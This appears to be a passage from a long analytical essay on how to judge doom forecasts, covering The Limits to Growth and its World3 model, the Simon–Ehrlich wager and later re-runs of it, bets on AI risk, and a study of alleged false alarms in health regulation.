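For ten of the nineteen resources, the lifetime with growing use ends before 2000. Critics took these numbers as forecasts. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner (2014) traces the charge to a 1972 *New York Times* review claiming that the book predicted the depletion of many resources by about 1990. He dates the broader claim, that the book had forecast global collapse before 2000, to a 1989 *Forbes* article by Ronald Bailey. Turner defends the book and takes this history from another defender, Ugo Bardi, but the book's 1972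 text supports him on the main point.

Meadows and colleagues calculated how long known reserves would last if use kept growing at the same rate, but added that actual availability would depend on "factors much more complicated". When they modelled chromium with better mining technology, rising costs and substitution, the estimated lifetime of its reserves rose from 95 years to 125. In their world model, they assumed enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. They concluded that most important resources would be "extremely costly" a hundred years later, in 2072.

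*The Limits to Growth* did invite the misreading, however. It described the figures that assumed growing use as each resource's "probable lifetime" and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. It also opened the discussion with a passage from an American government report that called supplies of gold, zinc and lead insufficient to meet demand.

So the book did not predict that metals would run out before 2000. But the table was a poor guide even to what it was meant to illustrate. Meadows and colleagues included the fivefold increase in reserves to show that large discoveries would delay exhaustion only briefly. The copper mined since 1970 and present reserves together already total about five times the reserves in the table, and prospectors are still finding more.

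### How World3 produces a collapse

The book's model, World3, grew out of a prototype by Jay Forrester, an engineer at the same institute. It tracks five main stocks from 1900 to 2100: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Meadows and colleagues used one average population for the whole world instead of separate countries, one class of long-lived pollutant, and a single resource that represents every fuel and metal.

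Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for building factories. Other loops restrain growth. When food per person falls, more people die, and as resources run down, mining needs more machinery, which leaves less for everything else. According to Turner, mining takes 5 percent of all capital in the model until half the resources are gone. Its share then climbs steeply, reaching 50 percent when 30 percent of the resources are left.

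These restraints could in principle slow growth gently, but they fail to do so because they act late. Children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to seventy years after couples start having only two children. Pollution also takes time to do its damage. In the team's related study of the pesticide DDT, which assumed that farmers began to cut back in 1970 and stopped using it in 2000, the amount in fish still rose for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. Meadows and colleagues compared the situation to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed. A fast-growing economy passes the sustainable level before the effects become obvious, and by then it has also used up part of what sustained it.

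In the "standard run", the modellers assumed that people would keep behaving as they had since 1900. Industry grows until it has depleted much of the nonrenewable resources. Mining then takes so much capital that too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Farming declines with industry because it depends on it for fertilizer and energy. Finally, hunger and poor health care push up the death rate. The book's graphs have no vertical scales and only a vague time axis, but Turner reads approximate dates from the output. Industrial output per person falls sharply from about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population falls from about 2030 by about half a billion per decade.

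In further runs of their model, Meadows and colleagues removed one limit at a time. With twice the resources, pollution ends growth. With recycling and strict pollution control as well, farmland runs short. Even with all their technical remedies combined, growth ends before 2100. They avoided collapse only when they also held population and capital steady by deliberate policy.

*The Limits to Growth* stated, "None of these computer outputs is a prediction," and called the exact timing "not meaningful". It aimed to identify the general pattern, as someone who throws a ball knows that it will come down without knowing where. It was confident about that pattern, and said that without a major change in the system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". This is a forecast, though a conditional one with a distant deadline, and it is much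 bolder than the disclaimers around it.

### Comparisons with later data

Turner's *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) was the first well-known check. He compared 1970–2000 data on population, births, deaths, food, services, industrial output, resources and pollution with three of the original scenarios. The data fitted the standard run best and fitted the comprehensive technology and stabilised world scenarios poorly. In 2014 he extended most of the data to 2010 and found the same result, although carbon dioxide, his measure of pollution, had risen more slowly than in the model.

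The fit is weakest for remaining resources, the variable that causes the collapse. Calculating the fraction that remains requires knowing the initial amount, for which Turner had to use a low and a high estimate from the literature on energy. The low estimate matched the standard run, and the high one, two and a half times as large, matched the scenario with comprehensive technology. In *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015), Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues calibrated a later version of World3 to data for 1995–2012 and also warned that resources and persistent pollution cannot easily be checked against available data.

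Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model: business as usual, business as usual with more resources, a technology scenario and a stabilised world. Her ranking differed from Turner's. The two closest matches to the data were the run with more resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and the technology scenario, in which growth stops and a milder decline follows. The stabilised world matched least, but she noted that the differences were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant". Commentators often cite her work as confirming Turner's. Both found that the model tracks the data, but they disagreed about which scenario fits best.

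Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, repeatedly ran the 2005 version of the model and adjusted its parameters to fit the data better, instead of choosing among existing scenarios. According to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*, they varied thirty-five parameters against eight data series. The best fit had the same overshoot and collapse, but most peaks were higher and came a few years later. Resilience, a website sympathetic to the book, dates the fall in industrial output to the mid-2020s and the fall in population to the mid-2030s. A newer evaluation, described in the blog post *Limits to Growth Update*, projects a later and more gradual decline.

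The first of Turner's dates has passed, and industrial output per person did not fall sharply from 2015. United Nations figures show that manufacturing output per person was about 16 percent higher in 2023 than in 2015. The death rate rose in 2020 and 2021 because of Covid-19 and has since fallen back. The standard run does not include epidemics, so that rise is not evidence for it.

### The economists' objections

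William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, published the best-known technical attack, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", in 1973. He complained that Forrester had hardly tested the prototype's equations against evidence and had left out continuing technical progress and the substitution of plentiful materials for scarce ones. When Nordhaus changed such assumptions, the collapse disappeared. He also objected that births rise with income in the model, when in reality they fall. Forrester and two co-authors replied that he had judged equations one at a time. The births equation described the effect of income with everything else held fixed, they said, and the model as a whole produced falling birth rates. Turner makes the same reply to Nordhaus's second paper, published in 1992.

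That reply addresses the complaint about single equations but not the more important one about technology. In the book's runs, technology mostly arrives as a single improvement. For instance, pollution per unit of output drops to a quarter of its former level in 1975. If output grows by 4 percent a year, it quadruples in about 35 years, and total pollution is back where it started. If pollution per unit instead falls by 4 percent every year, total pollution never rises. A group at the University of Sussex made this argument in *Models of Doom* (1973) and found that steady progress in resources and pollution control could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Nordhaus estimated in 1992 that limited resources and environmental damage would slow growth by only about a quarter to a third of a percentage point a year, which ordinary technical progress could easily outweigh.

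Meadows and colleagues answered this too, arguing that improvement gets harder as it proceeds. They cited a sugar-processing plant where removing all the organic waste from the water would cost a hundred times as much as removing 30 percent of it. Results since then have varied by pollutant. Governments have almost eliminated lead from petrol, while carbon dioxide emissions are still higher than in 1972. Neither endless improvement nor a one-time improvement is a safe assumption for every sector, and whether the model ends in collapse depends largely on which is assumed.

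Turner dismisses the Sussex book, repeating Bardi's verdict that it applied tests suited to linear models, needlessly demanded that World3 also run backwards in time, and attacked the modellers personally. Those complaints may be fair, but they do not address the argument about steady progress.

Another objection is that the World3 model is fragile. Foresight Institute's *acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism* repeats the claim that a 10 percent change in three parameters removes the collapse. Turner reproduced the change and found that it only delayed the collapse, with industrial output per person staying level for decades before it fell. His argument is stronger on this point, but he overreaches when he adds that a fragile model could not have matched forty years of data. The modellers had tuned World3 to the trends of 1900–1970, and those trends mostly continued. Even a fragile model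 could have matched the data during that time, because the disputed parameters affect what happens when the trends stop.

### Whether a good fit can reveal a coming collapse

Suppose one forecaster expects output to grow by 2 percent a year until 2100, and another expects the same growth until 2030, then a fall of 3 percent a year. Even if forty years of data up to 2010 match both forecasts perfectly, they give no reason to prefer either, because the likelihood ratio is 1. The small differences Herrington found between scenarios are a real example of this problem.

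World3 is somewhat more informative than the example, because growth in the standard run slows before it reverses. Turner took the slower growth of industrial output per person by 2007 as a sign of an approaching peak. But growth also slows in an economy that is levelling off without collapsing. The modellers wrote that their graphs were valid only up to the point "at which growth comes to an end and collapse begins". The comparisons therefore test the part of the graph on which optimists and pessimists agree.

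*Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* argues that the World3 model becomes predictive as its turning point approaches, much as meteorologists can forecast the path of a storm once it is near. But no one has observed a world economy collapse in the way World3 describes, while meteorologists have observed thousands of storms.

Checking the mechanism would be more useful than checking the curves. If the standard run is right, mining and drilling should be taking a rapidly growing share of the world's capital. Companies now invest roughly a trillion dollars a year in supplying oil, gas and coal, about 4 percent of all investment. That is a rough measure, and it leaves out metals, but it is close to the 5 percent that the modellers assumed for the years of plenty. (It has no bearing on a collapse caused by pollution, which is the version Herrington found closer to the data.)

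### Scoring forecasts that have not come due

The central forecast of *The Limits to Growth* has neither failed nor succeeded, because its deadline is decades away. Both critics and defenders have judged it too early. Critics group it with Ehrlich's famine predictions as a failed prophecy, while Herrington (2022), a defender, subtitled *The Limits to Growth model* "still prescient 50 years later".

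| Forecast | Date | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jevons: growth of 3.5 percent a year in British coal use must end | Within about a century | Right |
| Hubbert: American oil output peaks and then declines | About 1970 | Right for almost forty years, then wrong |
| Hubbert: world oil output peaks | About 2000 | Wrong |
| Standard run, as Turner dates it: industrial output per person falls | From about 2015 | Wrong |
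| Standard run, as Turner dates it: population falls | From about 2030 | Open |
| Meadows and colleagues: most important resources become extremely costly | By about 2072 | Open |
| Meadows and colleagues: growth ends if the system does not change | By about 2072 | Open |

A base rate has to exclude forecasts that are still open. If one of ten warnings came true, four failed and five are open, the share that came true so far is one in five of those resolved. Counting the open ones as failures would lower it to one in ten.

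A forecast can lose some credibility before its deadline, depending on how the forecaster spread the risk over time. Suppose someone predicts a collapse between 2000 and 2100 and thinks every year equally likely. About a quarter of that period has passed without a collapse. The chance of that is about 74 percent if the forecast is right and 100 percent if no collapse is coming, so a reader who began at even odds should now give the forecast a probability of about 43 percent. If the forecaster had placed all the risk after 2030, the years so far would not have changed the odds.

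Forecasters can also delay the test of a forecast by moving its date. Nebel and colleagues had a good reason to move the date, since they had better data. But theirs is a new forecast with its own deadline, and the earlier one still missed in 2015.

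## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and other bets

Both sides of a bet agree on the measure and the deadline in advance, so forecasters who bet money cannot move the date afterwards. Julian Simon complained in 1980 that Ehrlich made wild statements without facing the consequences of being wrong. In *Social Science Quarterly* he offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials not controlled by government, including grain and oil, would not rise "in the long run". Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

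### The terms and the payment

Ehrlich accepted together with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and, on paper, bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy (2020, Institute of Economic Affairs; reprinted by Human Progress, a Cato Institute website) report that Simon then cut the stake to $1,000 and that Ehrlich's side complained. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities of metal cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they cost less.

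The contract, dated 6 October 1980, also voided the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990, presumably because wars push up the price of metals. This clause nearly applied, because Iraq had invaded Kuwait that August and American troops were already in Saudi Arabia, but they did not start fighting until January 1991.

The two sides took unequal risks. Ehrlich's group could lose no more than the value of the basket, because a price cannot fall below zero, but prices can rise without limit, so Simon's possible losses were unlimited. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) compares his position to a short sale, in which an investor profits if a price falls.

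In October 1990 Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07 and a sheet of metal prices. According to Weeks, in *The Bet* (2014), there was no note. Accounts differ on how far the prices had fallen. Hannah Ritchie writes in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) that the $1,000 basket "had dropped by $576", which would be a fall of 58 percent. Pooley and Tupy put the real fall at 36 percent.

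The two figures agree if Ehrlich reckoned the sum in 1990 dollars. The American consumer price index (CPI) stood at 84.0 in September 1980 and at 132.7 in September 1990, so:

cost of the basket in 1990 if it had kept pace with inflation: $1,000 × 132.7 ÷ 84.0 = $1,580

actual cost in 1990: $1,580 − $576 = $1,004

real fall: $576 ÷ $1,580 = 36 percent

In 1980 dollars the loss was only about $365. Ritchie's own figures for the separate metals are consistent with that. She finds that tin and tungsten became more than 60 percent cheaper, copper about 20 percent cheaper, and nickel and chromium only slightly cheaper, an average drop of roughly a third.

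The same arithmetic disproves a common claim that all five metals in the bet became cheaper even before adjusting for inflation. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) makes this claim, and *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) repeats it. But the basket cost slightly more in 1990 than in 1980. Tin fell from $8.72 a pound to $3.88, according to *Wired* magazine figures quoted in a mailing-list message, *RE: ECON: Simon vs Ehrlich*. Chromium fell from $3.90 to $3.70. These declines reduced the $200 of tin to $89 and the $200 of chromium to $190, so the other three metals must have risen from $600 to about $725 in total.

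Copper and nickel were among the metals whose nominal prices rose. MetalCharts gives copper's average price as $0.99 a pound in 1980 and $1.29 in 1989, and it was still about $1.23 in 1990. After adjusting for inflation, all five metals became cheaper, and the contract specified inflation-adjusted prices, so Simon won fairly.

### Whether Simon was lucky

Simon's critics say he was lucky with the starting date. Meadows (1991), lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, reported the argument a few months after the bet ended. When the bet began in 1980, an oil shock had just raised the price of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce, including metals. Oil then became cheap again, and so did metals.

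Tin, which accounted for about $227 of the $576, is a good test of this explanation. An international cartel had been propping up the price by keeping a quarter of the world's yearly output off the market. In October 1985 the cartel ran out of money, and within months the price had fallen from $5.50 a pound to $2.50. By then Brazil had opened rich new deposits, and packagers had switched to aluminium and plastic. As Simon expected, high prices had produced new supplies and substitutes. But nobody in 1980 could have known that the cartel would fail before the bet ended, so luck also played a part.

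Several economists have re-run the bet over other periods to see how often each side would have won. Kiel and colleagues used prices from 1900 to 2008 and calculated, for every possible starting year, how the real cost of a basket with equal dollar amounts of the five metals changed over ten years. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. He would also have won 59.5 percent of 84 bets lasting twenty-five years. The decade of the actual bet, 1980 to 1990, was among the fifteen worst for him.

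These 99 bets are much weaker evidence than 99 separate bets would be. The 1980–1990 bet shares nine of its ten years with the 1981–1991 bet, so the two usually have the same winner. A single boom, such as the one in the 2000s, helps Ehrlich in every bet that ends during it. The period from 1900 to 2008 contains only about ten separate decades and four separate quarter-centuries. A fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses 38 percent of the time, so winning about six of ten decades would be no sign of an advantage. In an earlier article that Kiel and colleagues cite, McClintick and Emmett counted only the ten separate decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five.

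The design of the basket also favours Ehrlich. Suppose that over ten years one metal doubles in real price and another halves. If the two men bet on each metal separately, each wins once. But $200 of the first metal becomes worth $400 and $200 of the second becomes worth $100, so a basket that cost $400 is worth $500, and Ehrlich wins the bet on the basket. When prices swing widely around a level trend, a buyer of equal dollar amounts will come out ahead more often than not. This probably explains part of the difference between the results of Kiel and colleagues and those of Ritchie, who treated each metal as a separate bet, decade by decade, and found that the two men would each have won about half the time.

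Emmett and Grabowski simulated the bet many times with random price changes modelled on the past. They estimated that Ehrlich would win 63 percent of such bets, a figure quoted in *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). They also found that Ehrlich would still have lost with a wider choice of resources in 1980, although he might have lost a few hundred dollars less. Because the simulation is based on historical prices, it does not independently confirm the result Kiel and colleagues obtained.

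| Re-run | Bets compared | Correction for inflation or wages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 99 overlapping decades, basket | CPI | Ehrlich wins 61.6 percent |
| Kiel and colleagues | 84 overlapping spans of 25 years, basket | CPI | Ehrlich wins 59.5 percent |
| Pooley and Tupy | 110 overlapping decades, basket | Hourly pay | Simon wins 54.2 percent |
| Pooley and Tupy | 73 overlapping decades, without war years | Hourly pay | Simon wins 69.9 percent |
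| Our World in Data | Separate decades, each metal on its own | CPI | About even |
| Emmett and Grabowski | Simulated repeats | Prices modelled on the past | Ehrlich wins 63 percent |

Pooley and Tupy got a different winner mainly by changing what they compared prices with. They used time prices, which express a price as the hours of work needed to pay it. Suppose the real price of copper stays level for ten years while real wages grow by 2 percent a year. Copper is no cheaper compared with other goods, but its time price falls by 18 percent and Simon wins. With time prices, he would have won 54.2 percent of the bets between 1900 and 2019. (No whole number out of 110 comes to 54.2 percent, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

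In their long-run figures, adjusting for wages gives a very different result from adjusting for consumer prices. Between 1900 and 2019 the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold and the hourly pay of blue-collar workers about 236-fold, so the time price fell by 87 percent. But consumer prices also rose about thirtyfold, so the basket's real price hardly changed, and nearly all of the fall in its time price came from higher wages.

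Time prices are a good way to measure how much metal people can afford, which is far more than their great-grandparents could. They are less useful for judging whether metals are becoming scarce, because wages can rise for reasons unrelated to mining. The 1980 contract adjusted metal prices for consumer inflation instead, so Pooley and Tupy were evaluating a bet with different terms.

Their other change is harder to accept. They applied the war clause to the whole period and dropped the 37 years in which, by their count, the United States was at war. This raised Simon's share of the remaining 73 bets to 69.9 percent. Their list of wars includes the War on Terror, which began in 2001. Kiel and colleagues found that 1998 to 2008 was Ehrlich's best decade in the series. Kirchner attributes the boom of those years to China's industrialisation, which would have raised metal prices even without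 the war in Afghanistan.

The long-run record is better evidence than any of these win rates. Ritchie finds that the real prices of the five metals in recent years were similar to those in 1900, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year. Kirchner found that an index of 42 commodities was lower in 2024 than in 1980, though copper and chromium had risen. David Jacks, the economist who compiled that index, sees a modest upward trend since 1950.

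Copper's price stayed level while output grew fortyfold. This is strong evidence against Ehrlich, because copper should have become much more expensive if growing demand had been exhausting these metals, as he believed. But a level price does not support Simon's claim that resources would keep getting cheaper either, unless the price is measured in hours of work.

The bet alone should not have changed most people's minds much. Suppose Ehrlich's view implied a 75 percent chance that the basket's price would rise over any ten years, and Simon's implied a 60 percent chance that it would fall. A fall would then be 2.4 times as probable if Simon was right (60 ÷ 25). Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then have given Simon's a probability of about 71 percent.

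### The rematch they could not agree on

Simon offered to repeat the bet for $20,000, again on any resources Ehrlich chose, and Ehrlich declined. On 12 May 1995, in the *San Francisco Chronicle*, Simon widened the challenge to "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider responded three days later by offering to bet $1,000 on each of fifteen trends they expected to worsen over ten years.

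Five of their fifteen trends concerned the air: higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, more nitrous oxide, more ozone near the ground and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. Seven concerned land and living things: less cropland, soil, firewood, grain and ocean fish per person, less tropical forest, and fewer species. The other three were more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts, and a wider gap in wealth between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity. Econlib (2008) reprints the list with their reason for each choice. They chose warming, for instance, because it could bring more droughts and floods.

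Simon turned down all fifteen because he wanted to bet on welfare itself. He suggested life expectancy, illness, food supplies, fish consumption including farmed fish, and deaths from skin cancer. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and whose opponents will bet only on the weather or the state of the track. He also objected that some of the trends depended on government policy, which he thought often stopped people from solving environmental problems. Finally, he argued that pollution tends to rise when a country first grows rich and to fall later.

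Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, reproduces their scores in *Truth Serum*. From 1994 to 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With the most recent data available, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, with three still uncertain. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted but later fell steeply.

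Simon did much better on his own measures. World life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994, and it had reached 68.7 by 2004 and 72.6 by 2018. People had more calories to eat, and fish consumption per person, including farmed fish, grew by 7 percent in the first ten years. Only skin cancer went slightly against him. Desrochers and colleagues concluded that these results "largely validated" his optimism.

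That verdict is too generous, because each side had proposed measures that it expected to win on, so neither score can show which side understood the world better. An optimist in 1995 would also have predicted more carbon dioxide and, with a growing population, less cropland per person. Caplan notes that people burn less firewood as they become richer, so a fall in firewood per person could even be good news. Winning such bets would have done little to support Ehrlich and Schneider's theory.

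Life expectancy is more informative, at least about Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of a substantial rise in the death rate. But anyone who thinks prosperity is damaging the conditions it depends on would also expect people to live longer until the damage begins to affect their health. Simon's Olympic comparison has the same weakness, because runners will eventually slow down if the track is crumbling. A ten-year bet on welfare cannot distinguish lasting progress from progress at the expense of the future. Betting on carbon dioxide has a different limitation, since the amount of gas does not show how much harm it will do.

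Caplan, by contrast, thinks the prospect of losing money made Ehrlich reasonable, since the fifteen claims are mild and free of his usual exaggeration. This is a fair criticism of Ehrlich, who had once forecast hundreds of millions of deaths and was now offering to bet on somewhat less rice and wheat per person. But the claims are mild partly because a bet needs quantities that somebody measures every year, and such quantities seldom describe catastrophes.

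According to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), people have cited Simon's victory for decades as evidence that environmentalists are misguided doomsayers. They seldom mention that in 1996 he bet the forester David South $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall within five years. Simon paid early, in 1997, because he expected to lose.

The pessimist won another bet from the same period. In 1990 the climate scientist James Hansen bet $100 that one of the years from 1990 to 1992 would be the warmest on record by three measures. Meadows reports that Hansen won within six months. His opponent, Hugh Ellsaesser, did not change his mind and said that Hansen had been lucky.

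### What a price cannot show

Ehrlich did not change his mind either. He told people that the bet meant nothing and, in a comment Meadows quotes, compared Simon to a man falling from the top of the Empire State Building who says "how great things are going so far" as he passes the tenth floor. He still expected the metals to become more expensive, but called that a minor point. He worried most about the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb the damage people do to it.

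Ehrlich was right that the price of a metal is a poor measure of catastrophe. He would have won a bet on copper between 2003 and 2008, when it became several times more expensive while hundreds of millions of people in China were escaping poverty. He would have lost one in the early 1930s, when copper became very cheap because the world economy had collapsed and factories had stopped buying. His objection still sounds like an excuse, since he had chosen the metals himself and Simon's original offer had included grain. Food would not have helped him, however, as Kirchner finds that Simon would also have won in 1990 with all 42 commodities in his index.

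Some resources have no market price. Nobody owns the atmosphere, for example, so no seller can charge more as its capacity to absorb carbon dioxide runs down. For metals, Meadows reported a more radical argument, that prices have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a resource is nearly exhausted. By this argument, Ehrlich should have bet on the richness of mined ore or the capital needed to produce a ton of metal.

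Prices matter more than this argument implies. Mine owners who expected a shortage could make money by leaving ore in the ground to sell later, which would raise the price well before the ore ran out. But the price would rise early only if the owners foresaw the shortage, so a bet on prices is partly a bet on what mine owners believe.

A bet at even odds also rewards whoever is right more often than not, so it is the wrong way to test a warning of a rare disaster. A homeowner who bets every year that her house will not burn down will win nearly every time, but she should still buy insurance. A bet about an unlikely catastrophe is informative only if the odds are long and the loser can pay.

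### Bets on the end of the world

Bets on extinction have a more basic problem, because a pessimist who is right can't collect. Caplan's solution is for the optimist to pay first. Caplan (2017) published the terms of his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Caplan sent him $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, corrected for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. If it has, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the money in the meantime. To prevent arguments, Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* quotes the rule that the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

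It is tempting to read the two-to-one repayment as a 50 percent chance of doom, but the delay complicates this. Let p be the chance that the world ends before the deadline, n the number of years until then, and r the yearly rate at which the pessimist would discount a future payment if there were no danger. He breaks even when the $100 he receives now equals the expected cost of repaying $200 later:

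100 = 200 × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + r)^n

p = 1 − (1 + r)^n ÷ 2

With no discounting, Yudkowsky's side of the bet breaks even if the probability of doom is 50 percent. Over thirteen years, a discount rate of 2 percent lowers that break-even probability to 35 percent, and a rate of 5 percent lowers it to 6 percent. Someone who badly wants cash now could therefore take Yudkowsky's side while thinking doom quite unlikely.

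The bet also resembles a loan. If the world survives, Caplan will have doubled his money in real terms over thirteen years, a return of about 5.5 percent a year, which is respectable but no better than shares have typically earned. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, since that loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. So the bet is more useful as a public statement of belief than as a way for either man to make money.

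A bet is a more convincing statement when its deadline is shorter. Greg Colbourn, an activist who wants to stop the development of advanced AI, accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky for $250 against $500. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet he made with another optimist, who puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. In 2024 the optimist gave 10,000 euros to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe 20,000 euros, adjusted for inflation. That is like borrowing at about 20 percent a year. Even with a discount rate of 5 percent, Colbourn would need to put the chance of doom at about 40 percent to break even.

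An optimist who pays first has to trust the pessimist to repay, but someone who expects the world to end soon has little reason to save. Colbourn found it hard to guarantee repayment when he tried to arrange more bets of this size. As with extinction warnings, anyone who looks back at these bets will find only wins for the optimist, however great the danger was. No contract can correct for this.

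Some people avoid this problem by betting on changes that would leave both sides alive to pay. Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects dramatic change but does not know whether it will be good or bad. Karnofsky can win $5,000 either way, and Caplan judges the result.

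*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet made in August 2026 that has a more exact measure. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that real output per person in the United States will grow by at least 15 percent in a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it will not. At these odds, MacAskill's side would break even on average if the chance of such growth were 20 percent. The bet is on growth, not catastrophe. MacAskill's side would win if AI made Americans much richer and harmed nobody, and Moll's side would win if AI caused a disaster that wrecked the economy before it could boom.

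## Counting false alarms, missed warnings and averted harms

Bets can test only the few forecasts that two people will stake money on. Finding out how often warnings in general come true requires taking a fair sample of them and checking what happened in each case, but most people who cite past warnings do neither.

### What a list of failures can show

An online thread described how people once feared coffee, and suggested that fears about AI would prove equally foolish. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He replied that people have also feared things that did happen, and that one failed warning gives no reason to think warnings about AI will fail too.

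Suppose people issued 100 warnings over two centuries, and an optimist publishes a list of 20 that failed. He could compile this list if 90 of the 100 had failed, or if only 20 had and he included them all. Readers would see 20 failures either way, so the list has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help them distinguish the two cases. It shows only that at least 20 warnings failed. A random sample of 20 warnings would contain about 18 failures in the first case and about 4 in the second, so readers could easily tell the difference.

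Alexander looked for a more charitable reading of the argument. The coffee story might show that a widespread fear can be wrong, but hardly anyone claims that a fear must be right because it is widespread. Or it might remind readers of other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But a pessimist can remind them of tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and al-Qaeda, which people worried about too little. To weigh the two sets of examples, a reader has to know which mistake is more common. Alexander placed the task of finding out "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

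He added that the coffee example may not even be a failed warning. Kings feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and people did meet in them to organise the revolutions of 1688 in England and 1789 in France.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four had been false alarms. Hansen and Tickner updated the study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

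Hansen and his co-authors wanted to test the objection that the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate harmless things. The principle holds that governments should act against a plausible danger before the evidence is conclusive. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the 88 cases came from four publications. One of these, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, is cited for 28 of the cases, alone or with other sources.

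A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" if a government had acted against the suspected danger, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 percent) that the danger did not exist. The researchers judged the evidence first from reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then from national agencies, and used journal articles only if there was neither.

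| Category | Cases | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Scientists lack or dispute the evidence | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence supports the danger | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No government acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
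| Regulatory false positive | 4 | A government acted against a danger that did not exist | Saccharin |

The best known of the four false positives is the swine flu warning of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire American population. The epidemic never came, and officials halted the programme in December because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in one of every 100,000 to 200,000 people who received it. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by then.

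Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, gave rats bladder cancer, and from 1977 the American government required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that it does not affect people in the same way. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, for many years after the late 1960s. Reviews eventually found irradiated food safe to eat. The fourth case is southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the blight to ruin the harvest, as it had in 1970. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

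The maize case looks more like luck than a false alarm under the definitions in the first section. The swine flu case is also uncertain. Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

The sample contained only warnings that somebody had already called false, so four out of 88, or about 5 percent, is not the error rate for warnings in general. The sample measures how reliable the critics' lists were, and they look unreliable, because the researchers judged nearly a third of the supposed scares to be real dangers.

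The definition also excludes some obvious false alarms. In 1998 a small study suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Large studies found no such link, but fewer British parents vaccinated their children, and Swansea had a measles epidemic in 2012–13. Because no government had restricted the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner classed the scare as an unregulated alarm. But that category also includes a real hazard, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker had to compensate thousands of injured women.

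If all 11 unregulated alarms and all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false, there would be 47 false alarms among the 88 cases, or 53 percent. So even if every other verdict is correct, the share of false alarms could be anywhere from 5 to 53 percent. Some of the undecided cases have become clearer since 2013. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization, for example, found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

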